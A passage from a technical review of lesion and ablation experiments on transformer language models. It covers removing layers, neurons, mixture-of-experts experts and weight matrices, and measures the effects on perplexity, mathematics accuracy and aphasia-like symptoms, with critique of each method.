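Removing a layer takes out all its heads and its feed-forward block at once, yet models tolerate the loss of most single layers too. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial and that removing any other raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. In the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium, *No Free Swap* (2026) measured modest increases in perplexity of 5.1% after removing layer 5, 6.5% after removing layer 13 and 5.4% after removing layer 15.

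Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, tested 31 of the 32 layers of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B by removing each one on its own. For 21 of them, removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.47, so 0.5 points is an increase of about 9%, or 0.09 nats per token. Removing layer 12, counting from zero, had the smallest effect and raised perplexity by 0.22 points, or 4%. Removing either of the first two layers was catastrophic.

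These figures make the symptomless single-layer lesions reported by Roll and colleagues less surprising. If deleting an entire middle layer changes the average prediction this little, damaging one layer in a model of similar size could easily leave its text free of recognisable symptoms, although its perplexity would still rise.

The number of indispensable layers varies between models. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, removed layers mostly in adjacent pairs and called a pair critical if removing it alone more than doubled perplexity. By this standard, 4 of the 14 pairs in Qwen3-1.7B were critical, 5 of 17 in Gemma-3-4B, 3 of 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3 of 20 in Qwen3-14B. The critical pairs were usually the first ones in the model.

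The pattern also holds in much larger models. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, removed single layers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, which have 80 layers each. Removing one of the first layers raised perplexity on web text above 10,000. Removing any other layer did far less harm, although the harm increased with depth. This trend is compatible with the results of *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, where MMLU accuracy was preserved but next-token prediction, which perplexity measures, got worse.

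Chen and Wei also trained two models with different designs on the same data. The usual design rescales the input to each layer's computations but leaves the residual stream alone. The alternative, Keel, also rescales the stream after each addition. Removing a shallow layer did more harm in Keel than in the usual design. How dispensable a layer is therefore depends partly on the architecture, so the results of a sweep don't reflect only what language processing requires.

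In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made an earlier, influential attempt to explain the profile. They deleted each layer in turn from eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, and also swapped adjacent layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, except that changing the first layer was catastrophic and the last layer was often sensitive too. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the exact order of some operations doesn't matter much.

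Lad and colleagues proposed that inference has four stages. The first layers combine tokens into words and names. The next layers add information about them but make little progress towards a prediction. After about the halfway point, many components jointly contribute to a prediction, and the last layers suppress unsuitable candidates. This would explain why the middle layers are robust, since removing one contributor among many changes little.

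The ablation profile fits these stages but doesn't establish them. Much of the evidence for them comes from other measurements, such as how far back heads attend and which neurons raise or lower token probabilities. Lad and colleagues also caution that the stages overlap and describe averages over many kinds of token. They regard the first layer as an extension of the initial token lookup, so removing it gives every later layer unfamiliar input. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, or because each of its layers holds fewer weights. The experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

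### Scores that predict which layers matter

Engineers remove layers to make models faster, and many choose them with a score calculated from the intact model. Basu and colleagues compare two such scores. Block Influence measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream, so a low value suggests that the layer does little. The other score tracks a small error introduced at the start of the network. If $h_t$ is the intact stream at layer *t* and $e_t$ the error, then

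$$V_t=\frac{\lVert e_t\rVert^2}{\lVert h_t\rVert^2},\qquad \rho_t=\frac{V_{t+1}}{V_t}.$$

A layer with $\rho$ close to 1 leaves the size of the error relative to the stream nearly unchanged, and Basu and colleagues treat such layers as candidates for removal.

When they used each score to select eight layers of LLaMA-2-7B, the two sets had no layer in common:

| Basis for selection | Layers removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy on four tests |
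|---|---|---|---|
| Block Influence | 21, 23–29 | 25.3 | 59.9% |
| Distance of ρ from 1 | 7, 9–14, 30 | 16.2 | 58.3% |
| Equal mixture of both | 10–14, 24, 26, 30 | 14.2 | 60.0% |

The Block Influence selection gave much worse perplexity, but the three selections are hard to tell apart by accuracy because each test had only 300 questions.

Neither score is a reliable substitute for removing the layers and measuring the result. In LLaMA-2-7B, the distance of ρ from 1 had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the harm from removing each layer. In Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.12 and could have been due to chance. Block Influence did not predict the harm significantly in either model. The scores and the measured harm probably disagree partly because removing any one of many layers does so little harm that small differences determine their ranking.

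Even a perfect ranking of individual layers wouldn't identify the best set to remove. Su and colleagues removed the four pairs from Gemma-3-4B that each did the least damage when removed alone. Perplexity was 581% higher than when they removed the best set of four. In Qwen3-1.7B, it was 33% higher.

### Critical layers for mathematics

A layer whose removal has little effect on average could still be essential for a particular task. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) looked for such layers in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They set all the attention and feed-forward weights of each layer to zero, one layer at a time, and tested each altered model on two sets of mathematics problems and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

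Accuracy on mathematics depended heavily on a few layers. The critical layer in Qwen was layer 23, and the most important in Llama were layers 15 and 18. Removing critical layers lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60% to 80%. No layer stood out on TriviaQA, where the largest drop from removing any layer was between 10% and 30%. However, removing one of the earliest layers could make a model incoherent.

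Nepal and colleagues repeated the sweep on three more versions of each model with different kinds of additional training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers remained critical. Further ablations showed that the components responsible can differ between critical layers. Both the attention heads and the feed-forward block contributed in layer 23 of Qwen, while removing the feed-forward block caused nearly all the damage in layer 18 of Llama.

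The contrast between the tasks may partly reflect the length of their answers. A mathematics solution can require ten correct steps, while a trivia question requires one short answer. If a lesion lowered the success rate of every step from 100% to 90%, the model would complete about 35% of ten-step solutions but still answer 90% of one-step questions. A mild general impairment would look like a specific loss of mathematics. Length doesn't readily explain why particular layers stand out on mathematics but not on TriviaQA, so those layers probably do something that matters more for mathematics.

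The layers whose removal harms mathematics might be needed for arithmetic in particular. The paper shows how the damaged models answered a question about how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. The right answer is 5. Without layer 23, Qwen set out a sensible plan in fluent English but calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300 and eventually answered 30 hours. Without layer 15, Llama also chose the right operations but calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. Two examples can't settle whether these layers are needed for arithmetic, but scoring the plan and the calculations separately would help test it. The case for specialised layers would also be stronger if removing some other layer harmed factual recall but not mathematics.

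### A few neurons whose loss disables the model

At the scale of neurons, the most striking result runs the other way. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would wreck the model. Testing every set was impossible, so they first ranked the neurons. They ran a 30-token passage through the model, added random noise to its token vectors 100 times, and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed on average:

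$$\text{Imp}(s)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|A_s^{\text{clean}}-A_{s,i}^{\text{noisy}}\right|.$$

They then set neurons to zero in order of this score, keeping the earlier ones at zero, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

Removing between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model, was enough to raise perplexity sharply. Removing three neurons from Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 9.98 to about $6\times10^{21}$. The effect was far smaller in Qwen2.5-32B, where removing 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101. By comparison, zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons in three models of 70 to 72 billion weights raised perplexity only gradually.

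The critical neurons were mostly in the outer layers, at the down matrix of the feed-forward block. The search found the same neurons for any passage longer than ten tokens, whatever its subject or language. Qin and colleagues report that 3 of more than 1.1 billion neurons were enough in a 72-billion-parameter model. This fraction isn't comparable with Li and Subramani's results, because they evidently count neurons differently and counted only a few hundred thousand in each of their smaller models.

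In the three largest models, accuracy fell to zero on all seven tests, which covered knowledge, science, programming, mathematics in English and other languages, factual questions and following instructions. Two of the tests were multiple choice, where guessing would score above zero, so the damaged models had apparently stopped giving usable answers.

A model that knew nothing and gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 256,000. A perplexity of $6\times10^{21}$ means that the damaged model gave the actual next tokens almost no probability, so it was confidently wrong, which missing knowledge alone would not explain. In the experiments of Lad and colleagues, deleting the first layer instead left the models highly uncertain.

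Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons control core language processing, but their results fit equally well with a supporting role, such as keeping the signals in the residual stream within the range that later layers can handle. Similarly, removing a radio's power supply stops both music and speech, although the power supply contains neither. To locate a function, an experimenter has to show that other abilities survive the lesion, and here none did. The two heads studied by Bick and colleagues are better evidence of localisation because removing them destroyed the choice of letters and left performance on other tests unchanged.

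The ranking method may also favour neurons with a supporting role. It scores the absolute change in activation, so a neuron with very large activations can rank highly just because they also fluctuate by large amounts. Qin and colleagues tried to rule out such outliers by repeating the test at three levels of numerical precision, and the results were almost identical. This shows that rounding errors didn't cause the collapse, but removing a neuron with unusually large activations would also give similar results at all three levels.

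### What a single removal can establish

If removing one component harms performance on a task more than matched random lesions do, the component is necessary for normal performance on that task while the rest of the model is intact. Tests on other tasks are needed to determine whether it carries content specific to that task or supports the whole network. Even the finding of necessity applies only to the model tested, as the reduced Llama shows.

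A null result supports a weaker conclusion, which is that the intact remainder of the model can do without the component on the chosen readout. The component may still be active and useful, with a contribution that is small or duplicated elsewhere. Qin and colleagues provide a particularly clear example. In two small Llama models they had found four critical neurons each, and they tested every possible subset of the four:

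| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

A sweep would have missed all eight neurons. Removing one of those in the 3B model even improved perplexity slightly, from 13.47 to 13.44.

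## Experiments that vary how much of a component is removed

Damaging a component by varying amounts produces a curve that shows how much the component can lose before a behaviour fails, while removing it completely gives only a single result. Partial damage can also distinguish components whose complete removal has similar effects, such as the gate and up matrices. However, experimenters usually express severity as a percentage, and removing the same percentage of two components can do very different amounts of damage.

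### What a partial mask does to a matrix

The random masks of Roll and colleagues zero each weight with probability *s*, the severity. Let one output of the intact matrix be $y=\sum_i x_iW_i$. Over many random masks, the damaged output $\tilde y$ has

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y]=(1-s)\,y,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde y]=s(1-s)\sum_i x_i^2W_i^2.$$

The mask therefore weakens the signal and adds a random error. The table lists the standard deviation of this error in units of $\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2W_i^2}$.

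| Severity | Average signal left | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

Dropout, a training technique that also zeroes numbers at random, divides the remaining numbers by $1-s$ to keep the average signal constant. If Roll and colleagues did the same, a matrix at 75% severity would produce a signal with normal average strength but an error four times as large, so the experiment would mostly measure tolerance of noise. The scaling factor also grows without limit as *s* approaches 1, so a series of rescaled lesions would not lead smoothly to complete removal.

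### A sweep through five small models

The main experiment covered five models of about one billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In every layer, Roll and colleagues took each of the seven weight matrices in turn, zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights, ran the model on twenty prompts and then restored the matrix. Five prompts asked for a short description or story, five for an exact repetition, five for a yes or no, and five for a choice among six words. The models always picked the most probable next token and wrote at most 80 tokens. Gemini then marked the responses for 21 symptoms.

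This produced 112,426 scored outputs from damaged models, though many of them repeat the same combination of lesion and prompt. Without the repeats, and with the intact models' outputs included, 55,279 remain. Roll and colleagues averaged the responses to each lesion into a symptom profile, a list of 21 percentages. They then compared feed-forward with attention lesions only where the model, layer and severity were the same, which gave 360 comparisons. If $d_k$ is the average difference in the rate of symptom *k*, the distance between the two kinds of lesion is

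$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{21} d_k^2}.$$

The result was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66). The typical difference on a single symptom is much smaller. The largest difference, 2.72 points, was for responses whose meaning was unclear, and it accounts for more than half of the sum of squared differences. Feed-forward lesions produced more text that was vague, short or formulaic, and more drift away from the prompt. When asked to describe a boy pushing a girl, Gemma wrote "The boy has a thing" after losing the up matrix of one layer. After losing the key matrix of another layer, it repeated that the boy was pushing the girl.

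This kind of distance can't be negative, so even a meaningless grouping of the matrices would give a positive value. Roll and colleagues therefore shuffled the matrix labels within each combination of model, layer and severity, and the shuffled labels almost never gave a distance as large as the real one (p = 0.0002). They also tried all 35 ways of dividing the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four. The division into feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest distance, but grouping the attention output matrix with the feed-forward ones came close, at 3.27. The evidence for differences among the feed-forward matrices, or among the attention matrices, was weaker.

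At 100% severity the distance grew to 8.05 points. Moving from one severity to the next changed a profile by a median of 3.68 points, so over the whole sweep the kind of component mattered about as much as one step in severity. The difference between the two kinds of component is also too weak to identify individual lesions. A classifier that used one profile to predict whether the damage was in attention or in a feed-forward block reached a balanced accuracy of 0.553 on models held out of its training, where guessing gives 0.5.

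These numbers are small partly because most of the lesions had little effect. On the open-ended prompts, repetition, stock phrases and wandering off topic had an average rate of 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. Small models that always choose the most likely token often get stuck in loops even when intact. Comparing two lesions of the same model removes this shared baseline, and subtracting the intact rates hardly changed the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions. With light damage (25% severity), however, the difference reversed in the Gemma and Llama models for the six symptoms most associated with feed-forward lesions.

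The symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion, and lesions past about 70% of the way through a model had almost no effect on them. Among the heavier lesions, omitted function words and very short sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while false starts and distorted words peaked near 60% depth. Roll and colleagues suggest that early layers may determine meaning and grammar, and later layers the details of wording. But early damage also passes through more layers before it reaches the output, so it has more opportunity to spread. The effect of removing late layers also depends on how the damage is measured. In Chen and Wei's larger models, removing late layers raised perplexity more than removing middle ones.

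### Equal percentages and unequal damage

The gate matrices of Gemma 3 1B have 27 times as many weights as the key matrices, because each gate matrix turns the 1,152 numbers of the residual stream into 6,912, while each key matrix turns them into only 256. Zeroing 25% of the gate weights removes almost seven times as many weights as zeroing all the key weights. A gate lesion the size of a complete key lesion would have a severity of 3.7%, far below the lowest setting in the sweep. Comparing the two matrices at equal severity therefore means comparing lesions of very different sizes.

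The number of weights removed is also a poor measure of damage. In a check on Gemma, feed-forward ablation shifted the residual stream only about twice as far as key ablation. In a more extreme example from Qin and colleagues, removing the last of the critical neurons did far more damage than removing all the others.

The matched random lesions in Gemma showed that the location of the missing weights matters. But the key and gate lesions differed in size, and each was compared with a random lesion of its own size, so this comparison doesn't control for the size difference between them.

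Roll and colleagues tried to remove that difference in other ways. They paired each feed-forward lesion with the attention lesion of the same model, layer and severity whose answers were closest in word count, and a distance of 3.25 points remained. When they paired lesions by average number of symptoms instead, the distance was 4.60 points. Feed-forward lesions therefore don't differ from attention lesions merely by causing more symptoms or shorter answers.

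Two further controls match the disturbance inside the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the intact model, $P$, with those of the damaged one, $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\parallel Q)=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the lesion leaves every probability unchanged. In one Gemma and one Llama model, Roll and colleagues paired each feed-forward lesion with the attention lesion, of any severity, in the same layer that had the closest KL divergence. In half of the 96 pairs, the two KL divergences were within about 5% of each other. The symptom profiles within pairs still differed by a median of 28.3 points. Matching by the change in the last token's residual stream after the final layer also gave a median of 28.3 points, and matching on both measures gave 27.2.

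These distances are much larger than 3.73, but they compare individual profiles based on twenty responses each, whereas 3.73 comes from differences averaged over hundreds of lesions. One response changes a symptom's rate by five points, so two profiles that differ by a single response on each of nine symptoms are already 15 points apart. The distance of 28.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two equally well-matched attention lesions would be. Matching also covered only the first token after the prompt, and two lesions that disturb this token equally can diverge later in the response. The controls make it less likely that a difference in damage alone explains the results, but they don't rule it out.

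### The luck of the mask

Each partial lesion in the main sweep used one fixed random mask, so the same errors recurred on all twenty prompts and adding prompts could not average them out. To measure the effect of the mask, Roll and colleagues drew five masks for each of four matrices in four layers of Gemma, all at 75% severity, and compared simple features of the text such as length and repetition. Two lesions of the same matrix with different masks were on average 2.42 units apart, nearly as far as a key lesion was from a feed-forward lesion (2.51 units).

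The contrast was somewhat clearer for symptom profiles, in a smaller test with three masks in two layers. The average distance was 17.3 points between key and feed-forward lesions and 13.5 points between masks of the same matrix. A single partial lesion is therefore weak evidence about the matrix it damages. The comparison at 100% severity avoids this problem because a complete mask involves no random selection. The larger distance there is the best evidence in the sweep that attention and feed-forward lesions cause different failures.

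Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, repeated every lesion with 50 random draws. They worked with LLaVA 1.6, which names pictures with the help of a 13-billion-weight language model. In one of its 40 layers at a time, they selected between 10% and 100% of the units and disturbed each of their weights by random noise:

$$w'=w\,(1+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma),\qquad \sigma\in\{1.1,\dots,2.0\}.$$

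Severity here has two dimensions, the share of units affected and the strength of the noise. The experiment used ten levels of each and 185 pictures, and involved about 37 million naming attempts. Reliability between odd-numbered and even-numbered draws exceeded 0.998, so averaging over 50 draws had removed almost all the random variation.

This noise leaves the average weight unchanged, whereas a mask shrinks it. The noise still reverses the sign of 18% to 31% of the affected weights, depending on σ. The mildest settings lowered correct naming by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the most severe left only 10% to 25% of the answers correct. Damage within one layer can therefore severely impair even a model of this size, although Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms when they zeroed weights in a single layer of a seven-billion-weight model. The two results don't conflict, because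 noise makes a layer write wrong signals into the residual stream, and Yang and colleagues damaged several matrices at once.

### Why a symptom score can fall as damage grows

In the control experiment on the first thirteen layers of Gemma, complete removal of the gate or up matrices scored better than 75% damage:

| Matrix | Severity | Responses with any symptom | Average rate of repetition, stock phrases and off-topic text | Average length |
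|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 75% | 70% | 15.0% | 18.2 |
| Key | 100% | 80% | 18.3% | 2.9 |
| Gate | 75% | 100% | 80.0% | 22.1 |
| Gate | 100% | 90% | 61.7% | 1.0 |
| Up | 75% | 100% | 100% | 40.7 |
| Up | 100% | 90% | 61.7% | 1.0 |

At 75% severity, the models still produced enough words to repeat themselves and lose coherence, and the marking scheme counts both as symptoms. At 100%, they produced only punctuation, which the scheme handles poorly. A graph of symptoms alone would therefore falsely show partial recovery at the point where the models stop producing language. An extra category for responses without words would have recorded this failure.

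Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) introduced the marking scheme in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* and compared Gemini's marks with those of speech-language pathologists. On the 82 texts that more than one expert had marked, Gemini's agreement with the experts' majority view was 0.255, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.286. Gemini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed among themselves, but both figures are low. A simple average over symptoms would have given Gemini 0.794, mostly because it counts symptoms that nobody ever marked as perfect agreement.

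The lesioned models in that validation had severities of 10% to 40%. Three of the four severities in the later sweep are above 40%, so the scorer is least well validated where the outputs are most abnormal.

Other scorers also rated key and feed-forward damage differently, but they differed on which symptoms went with which kind of damage. On a balanced sample, the key and feed-forward profiles were 9.86 points apart when scored by Google's Gemma 4 E2B and 9.16 apart when scored by Gemini. The directions of the two differences had a cosine of −0.38, where 1 would mean the same pattern of symptoms and −1 the reverse. The symptoms one scorer linked to feed-forward damage therefore tended to be the ones the other linked to key damage. Agreement between Gemini and a scorer from the Qwen family was hardly better than chance, at 0.026.

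The results also depend on which symptoms are checked. After the complete key lesion, 80% of responses had at least one symptom under the full scheme. When Gemma 4 E2B checked for ten symptoms, it found at least one in 20% of responses, the same rate as for the intact model, even though the average output was a tenth of its normal length.

For this reason, the most useful check uses no scorer. Roll and colleagues computed ten features directly from the text, such as the share of characters that are letters and how many of the prompt's words the response reuses. The distance between attention and feed-forward lesions on these features was 0.295 standardised units over all severities, 0.528 at 75% and above, and 0.741 at 100%. The two kinds of damage therefore affect the text differently, and the difference grows with severity, but it is much less certain which clinical names fit these effects.

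### Graded damage to ranked components

Random masks damage a component without regard to which of its parts matter. An alternative is to rank the parts and damage progressively more of them in that order. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging Brains and Models* with the experts of OLMoE, an open model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 experts, 8 of which process each token. They replaced one expert's weights at a time with random values, then tested how well the model judged whether two sentences were similar in meaning and how reliably it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

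Damaging a single expert lowered the meaning score in 551 of the 1,024 cases, slightly more than the half expected if most of the changes were noise. A few experts had larger effects. Damaging expert 57 in the first layer lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.569 to 0.447, while damaging the fifteenth most important expert lowered it by less than 0.005.

They then damaged the harmful cases cumulatively, in steps of 10%, sparing four experts that ranked high on both tasks. At the first step the meaning score fell from 0.569 to 0.107 and grammatical accuracy from 75.4% to 57.4%. Both curves then levelled off. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy among the remaining experts, but the scores had little room to fall further, because guessing between two sentences gives 50%. Almost all the informative damage therefore happened within the first step. Each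 step was larger for grammar (about 100 of 1,020 experts) than for meaning (about 55).

The follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, examines that range with lesions of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, in OLMoE and in the dense model OLMo. In OLMoE this means about 5 to 20 experts. The corresponding units in OLMo are feed-forward neurons. To rank them, the researchers trained copies of each model on transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting and grammatically reduced, or Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but often makes little sense. They scored each unit by adding up, over its weights θ and the training steps *t*, the size of the weight times its gradient *g*:

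$$\text{Score}(u)=\sum_{\theta\in u}\sum_t\left|g_\theta^{(t)}\,\theta^{(t)}\right|.$$

A high score means that the unit's weights were large and that changing them would have affected how well the copy fitted the transcripts. The researchers then replaced the weights of the highest-scoring units in the original model with random values.

Their readout was a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test of spontaneous speech (SS), comprehension (C), repetition (R) and naming (N). They left out items that need pictures, objects or a clinician, and combined the rest into an Aphasia Quotient:

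$$\text{AQ}=2\left(\text{SS}+\frac{C}{12}+\frac{R}{10}+\frac{N}{4}\right).$$

The quotient runs from 0 to 100, and clinicians treat a score below 93.8 as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a loss of 0.2 to 1.1 points would have been enough for a diagnosis. The cut-off is also meant for the full test, given to people. We therefore learn very little from a damaged model falling below it, and more from how far and how fast the scores fall.

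Scores fell steadily as the lesions grew, and in both models the targeted lesions lowered them more than random lesions of the same number of units. With 2% lesions, the randomly damaged models still replied sensibly to "How are you today?", but OLMoE with the Broca-linked experts damaged replied only "Yes", and OLMo with the Wernicke-linked neurons damaged replied "You are not an AI model."

The random lesions match the number of experts but not how often the model uses them. An expert accumulates gradient only on tokens that the router sends to it, so the ranking favours frequently used experts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) found that among the experts active on a given token, the more frequently used ones were not reliably more important. If each use matters about equally, damaging a frequently used expert does more total harm because it affects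 more tokens. Random lesions matched for usage would show whether the ranking identifies anything beyond usage.

### Localisation in dense and mixture-of-experts models

In dense OLMo, Broca and Wernicke lesions lowered scores along similar curves and to similar final levels. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm than the Broca lesions, and the gap widened as the lesion size approached 2%. The experts in the two lists also corresponded to more distinct sets of grammatical phenomena than the neurons did, and this held for lists of 1% to 5% of the units. *Component-Level Lesioning* concludes that the mixture-of-experts design makes functions easier to localise.

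The comparison is less controlled than it appears, because the models differ in several ways besides design, any of which might contribute to the result. The pieces removed differ in size, since an expert in OLMoE is a block of 1,024 neurons that the model switches on or off together, whereas the units in OLMo are individual neurons. The seven-billion-weight OLMo also has 32 layers, twice as many as OLMoE, although the paper describes the two as sharing their depth and training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Deconstructing Pre-training* that the training data differed too, with OLMoE trained on a different mixture of text, containing more code and mathematics, and on 5 trillion tokens instead of 2.5 trillion.

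Wang, Li and their co-authors seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the architecture. They tested recall of simple relations, such as the country a capital belongs to, and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most probable tokens. Masking the top 1% of feed-forward neurons reduced performance by about 96% in OLMo but only about 35% in OLMoE. Masking the ten most important attention heads reduced performance by about half in OLMo and less than a tenth in OLMoE, even though ten heads are 1% of OLMo's total and 4% of OLMoE's. They describe knowledge in OLMoE as distributed.

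The two findings are compatible because they concern different properties. Damage is selective if lesions in different places cause different failures, and concentrated if a small lesion causes a large failure. OLMoE's experts could be more selective than OLMo's neurons even if OLMoE stores each fact in more places. Localisation requires selectivity. Concentration alone is not enough, because damage can be concentrated without being selective, as with the critical neurons of Qin and colleagues.

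The effect of removing experts from OLMoE depends on the layer. Engmann and colleagues chose a token, removed up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer, and measured the change in loss on the next token. In the layers they tested between 0 and 9, removing seven experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, or 9% in perplexity. In layer 15, the last one, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431, or 54% in perplexity.

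The sensitivity that Engmann and colleagues found at the end of the network looks like the reverse of what Roll and colleagues found in dense models. But Engmann and colleagues damaged only one token position, so later layers could still use intact information from all the earlier tokens. No layers remain after layer 15 to do this. They also measured loss, which is a more sensitive measure than symptoms.

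The strictest test of selectivity used a much larger model. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, which has 218 billion weights. Each of its layers uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, plus one that is always on. They selected six families of 16 experts, one family each for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, based on which experts the router favoured for that subject. They registered their predictions before removing any experts. A family counted as a module if removing it harmed its own subject clearly more than removing 16 random experts did, and if the worst harm to any other subject was at most a third of the harm to its own. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats per token.

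| Family removed | Own subject | Upper limit for random experts | Worst harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics passed on these averages, Spanish by only 0.002. Once Salomone and colleagues allowed for statistical uncertainty, only Arabic still passed. The result also depended on the measure. Mathematics looked selective by loss, but in small tests of problem-solving, removing its experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general questions. Five of the six families had a real effect on their own subject, so selecting experts by routing did find ones that matter, but mostly not ones that matter for only one subject.

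The way they defined the families may have hidden some specialisation. They appear to have removed the same sixteen expert numbers from every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next. A family chosen separately in each layer might have been more selective. When they instead removed up to 32 of the experts most shared across all subjects, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell gradually, by about 11 percentage points in total, with no sudden collapse.

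## Experiments that remove several layers or components together

Damage that causes no detectable symptoms in one layer can cause obvious ones when it is repeated in several layers. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Roll and colleagues found that lesions of a single layer caused no detectable symptoms and lesions of two components caused almost none. But when they zeroed 25% of the gate weights in several layers at once, the model fell into repetition loops at a rate of 0.41. Zeroing 25% of the key weights gave a rate of only 0.02, and the rate stayed near the intact model's until the severity of the key lesions reached 75%.

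In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, damaging one layer was enough to lower accuracy. Roll and colleagues zeroed 75% of one matrix in layer 7, 18 or 28, then tested the model on 70 items about grammar and meaning, each built on a minimal contrast between sentences. The gate lesion in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 percentage points on grammar and 30.0 points on meaning, while key and up lesions had little effect. Averaged over the three layers, the gate lesions lowered accuracy by 17.5 and 10.0 points, exactly a third of the figures for layer 7, so the gate lesions in layers 18 and 28 had no net effect. A similar check on the 7B model found no loss of accuracy, but it had only 20 items and tested a middle layer, whereas the vulnerable layer in the 3B model was an early one.

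The evidence that larger models need larger lesions is limited, because it comes from one 7B model, a few prompts and mainly one symptom. The gate lesions also removed far more weights than the key lesions.

Single-layer lesions can also harm this model by some measures. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers one at a time from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the programming test HumanEval+. The text remained largely fluent near these drops, so someone using a checklist of language symptoms could easily have missed them.

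The 7B result could arise because removing each layer has a small effect and these effects add up until symptoms appear, or equally because the layers can substitute for one another. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the effect of removing the layers together with the effects of removing them separately, using a finer-grained measure.

### Joint damage and the sum of its parts

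*No Free Swap* allows this comparison in GPT-2 Medium. The last two columns below convert its perplexities into loss.

| Layers removed | Perplexity | Increase | Added loss (nats) | Sum of single effects (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.19 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 20.17 | 5.1% | 0.050 | – |
| 13 | 20.43 | 6.5% | 0.063 | – |
| 15 | 20.23 | 5.4% | 0.053 | – |
| 5 and 15 | 21.45 | 11.8% | 0.111 | 0.103 |
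| 5, 13 and 15 | 23.46 | 22.3% | 0.201 | 0.165 |

Removing all three layers raised perplexity by 22.3%, whereas the increases from removing each layer alone sum to 17.0%. Part of this gap arises because percentage increases compound, so three independent increases of these sizes would give 18.0%. Independent effects add when measured in loss, but the joint increase in loss is still about a fifth larger than the sum of the separate increases. The interaction between layers 5 and 15 accounts for only 0.009 nats of this excess. The other 0.027 nats must come from the two pairs that include layer 13, or from an interaction among all three layers.

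Removing several components together can also do much less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied Accordion, a 24-layer mixture-of-experts model that can run each of layers 7 to 18 twice in succession with the same weights. The experiments removed only the second passes, so every layer still ran once. Damage is given in millinats (thousandths of a nat) per token.

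| Second passes removed | Joint cost | Sum of separate costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 8.07 | 24.65 | 0.33 |
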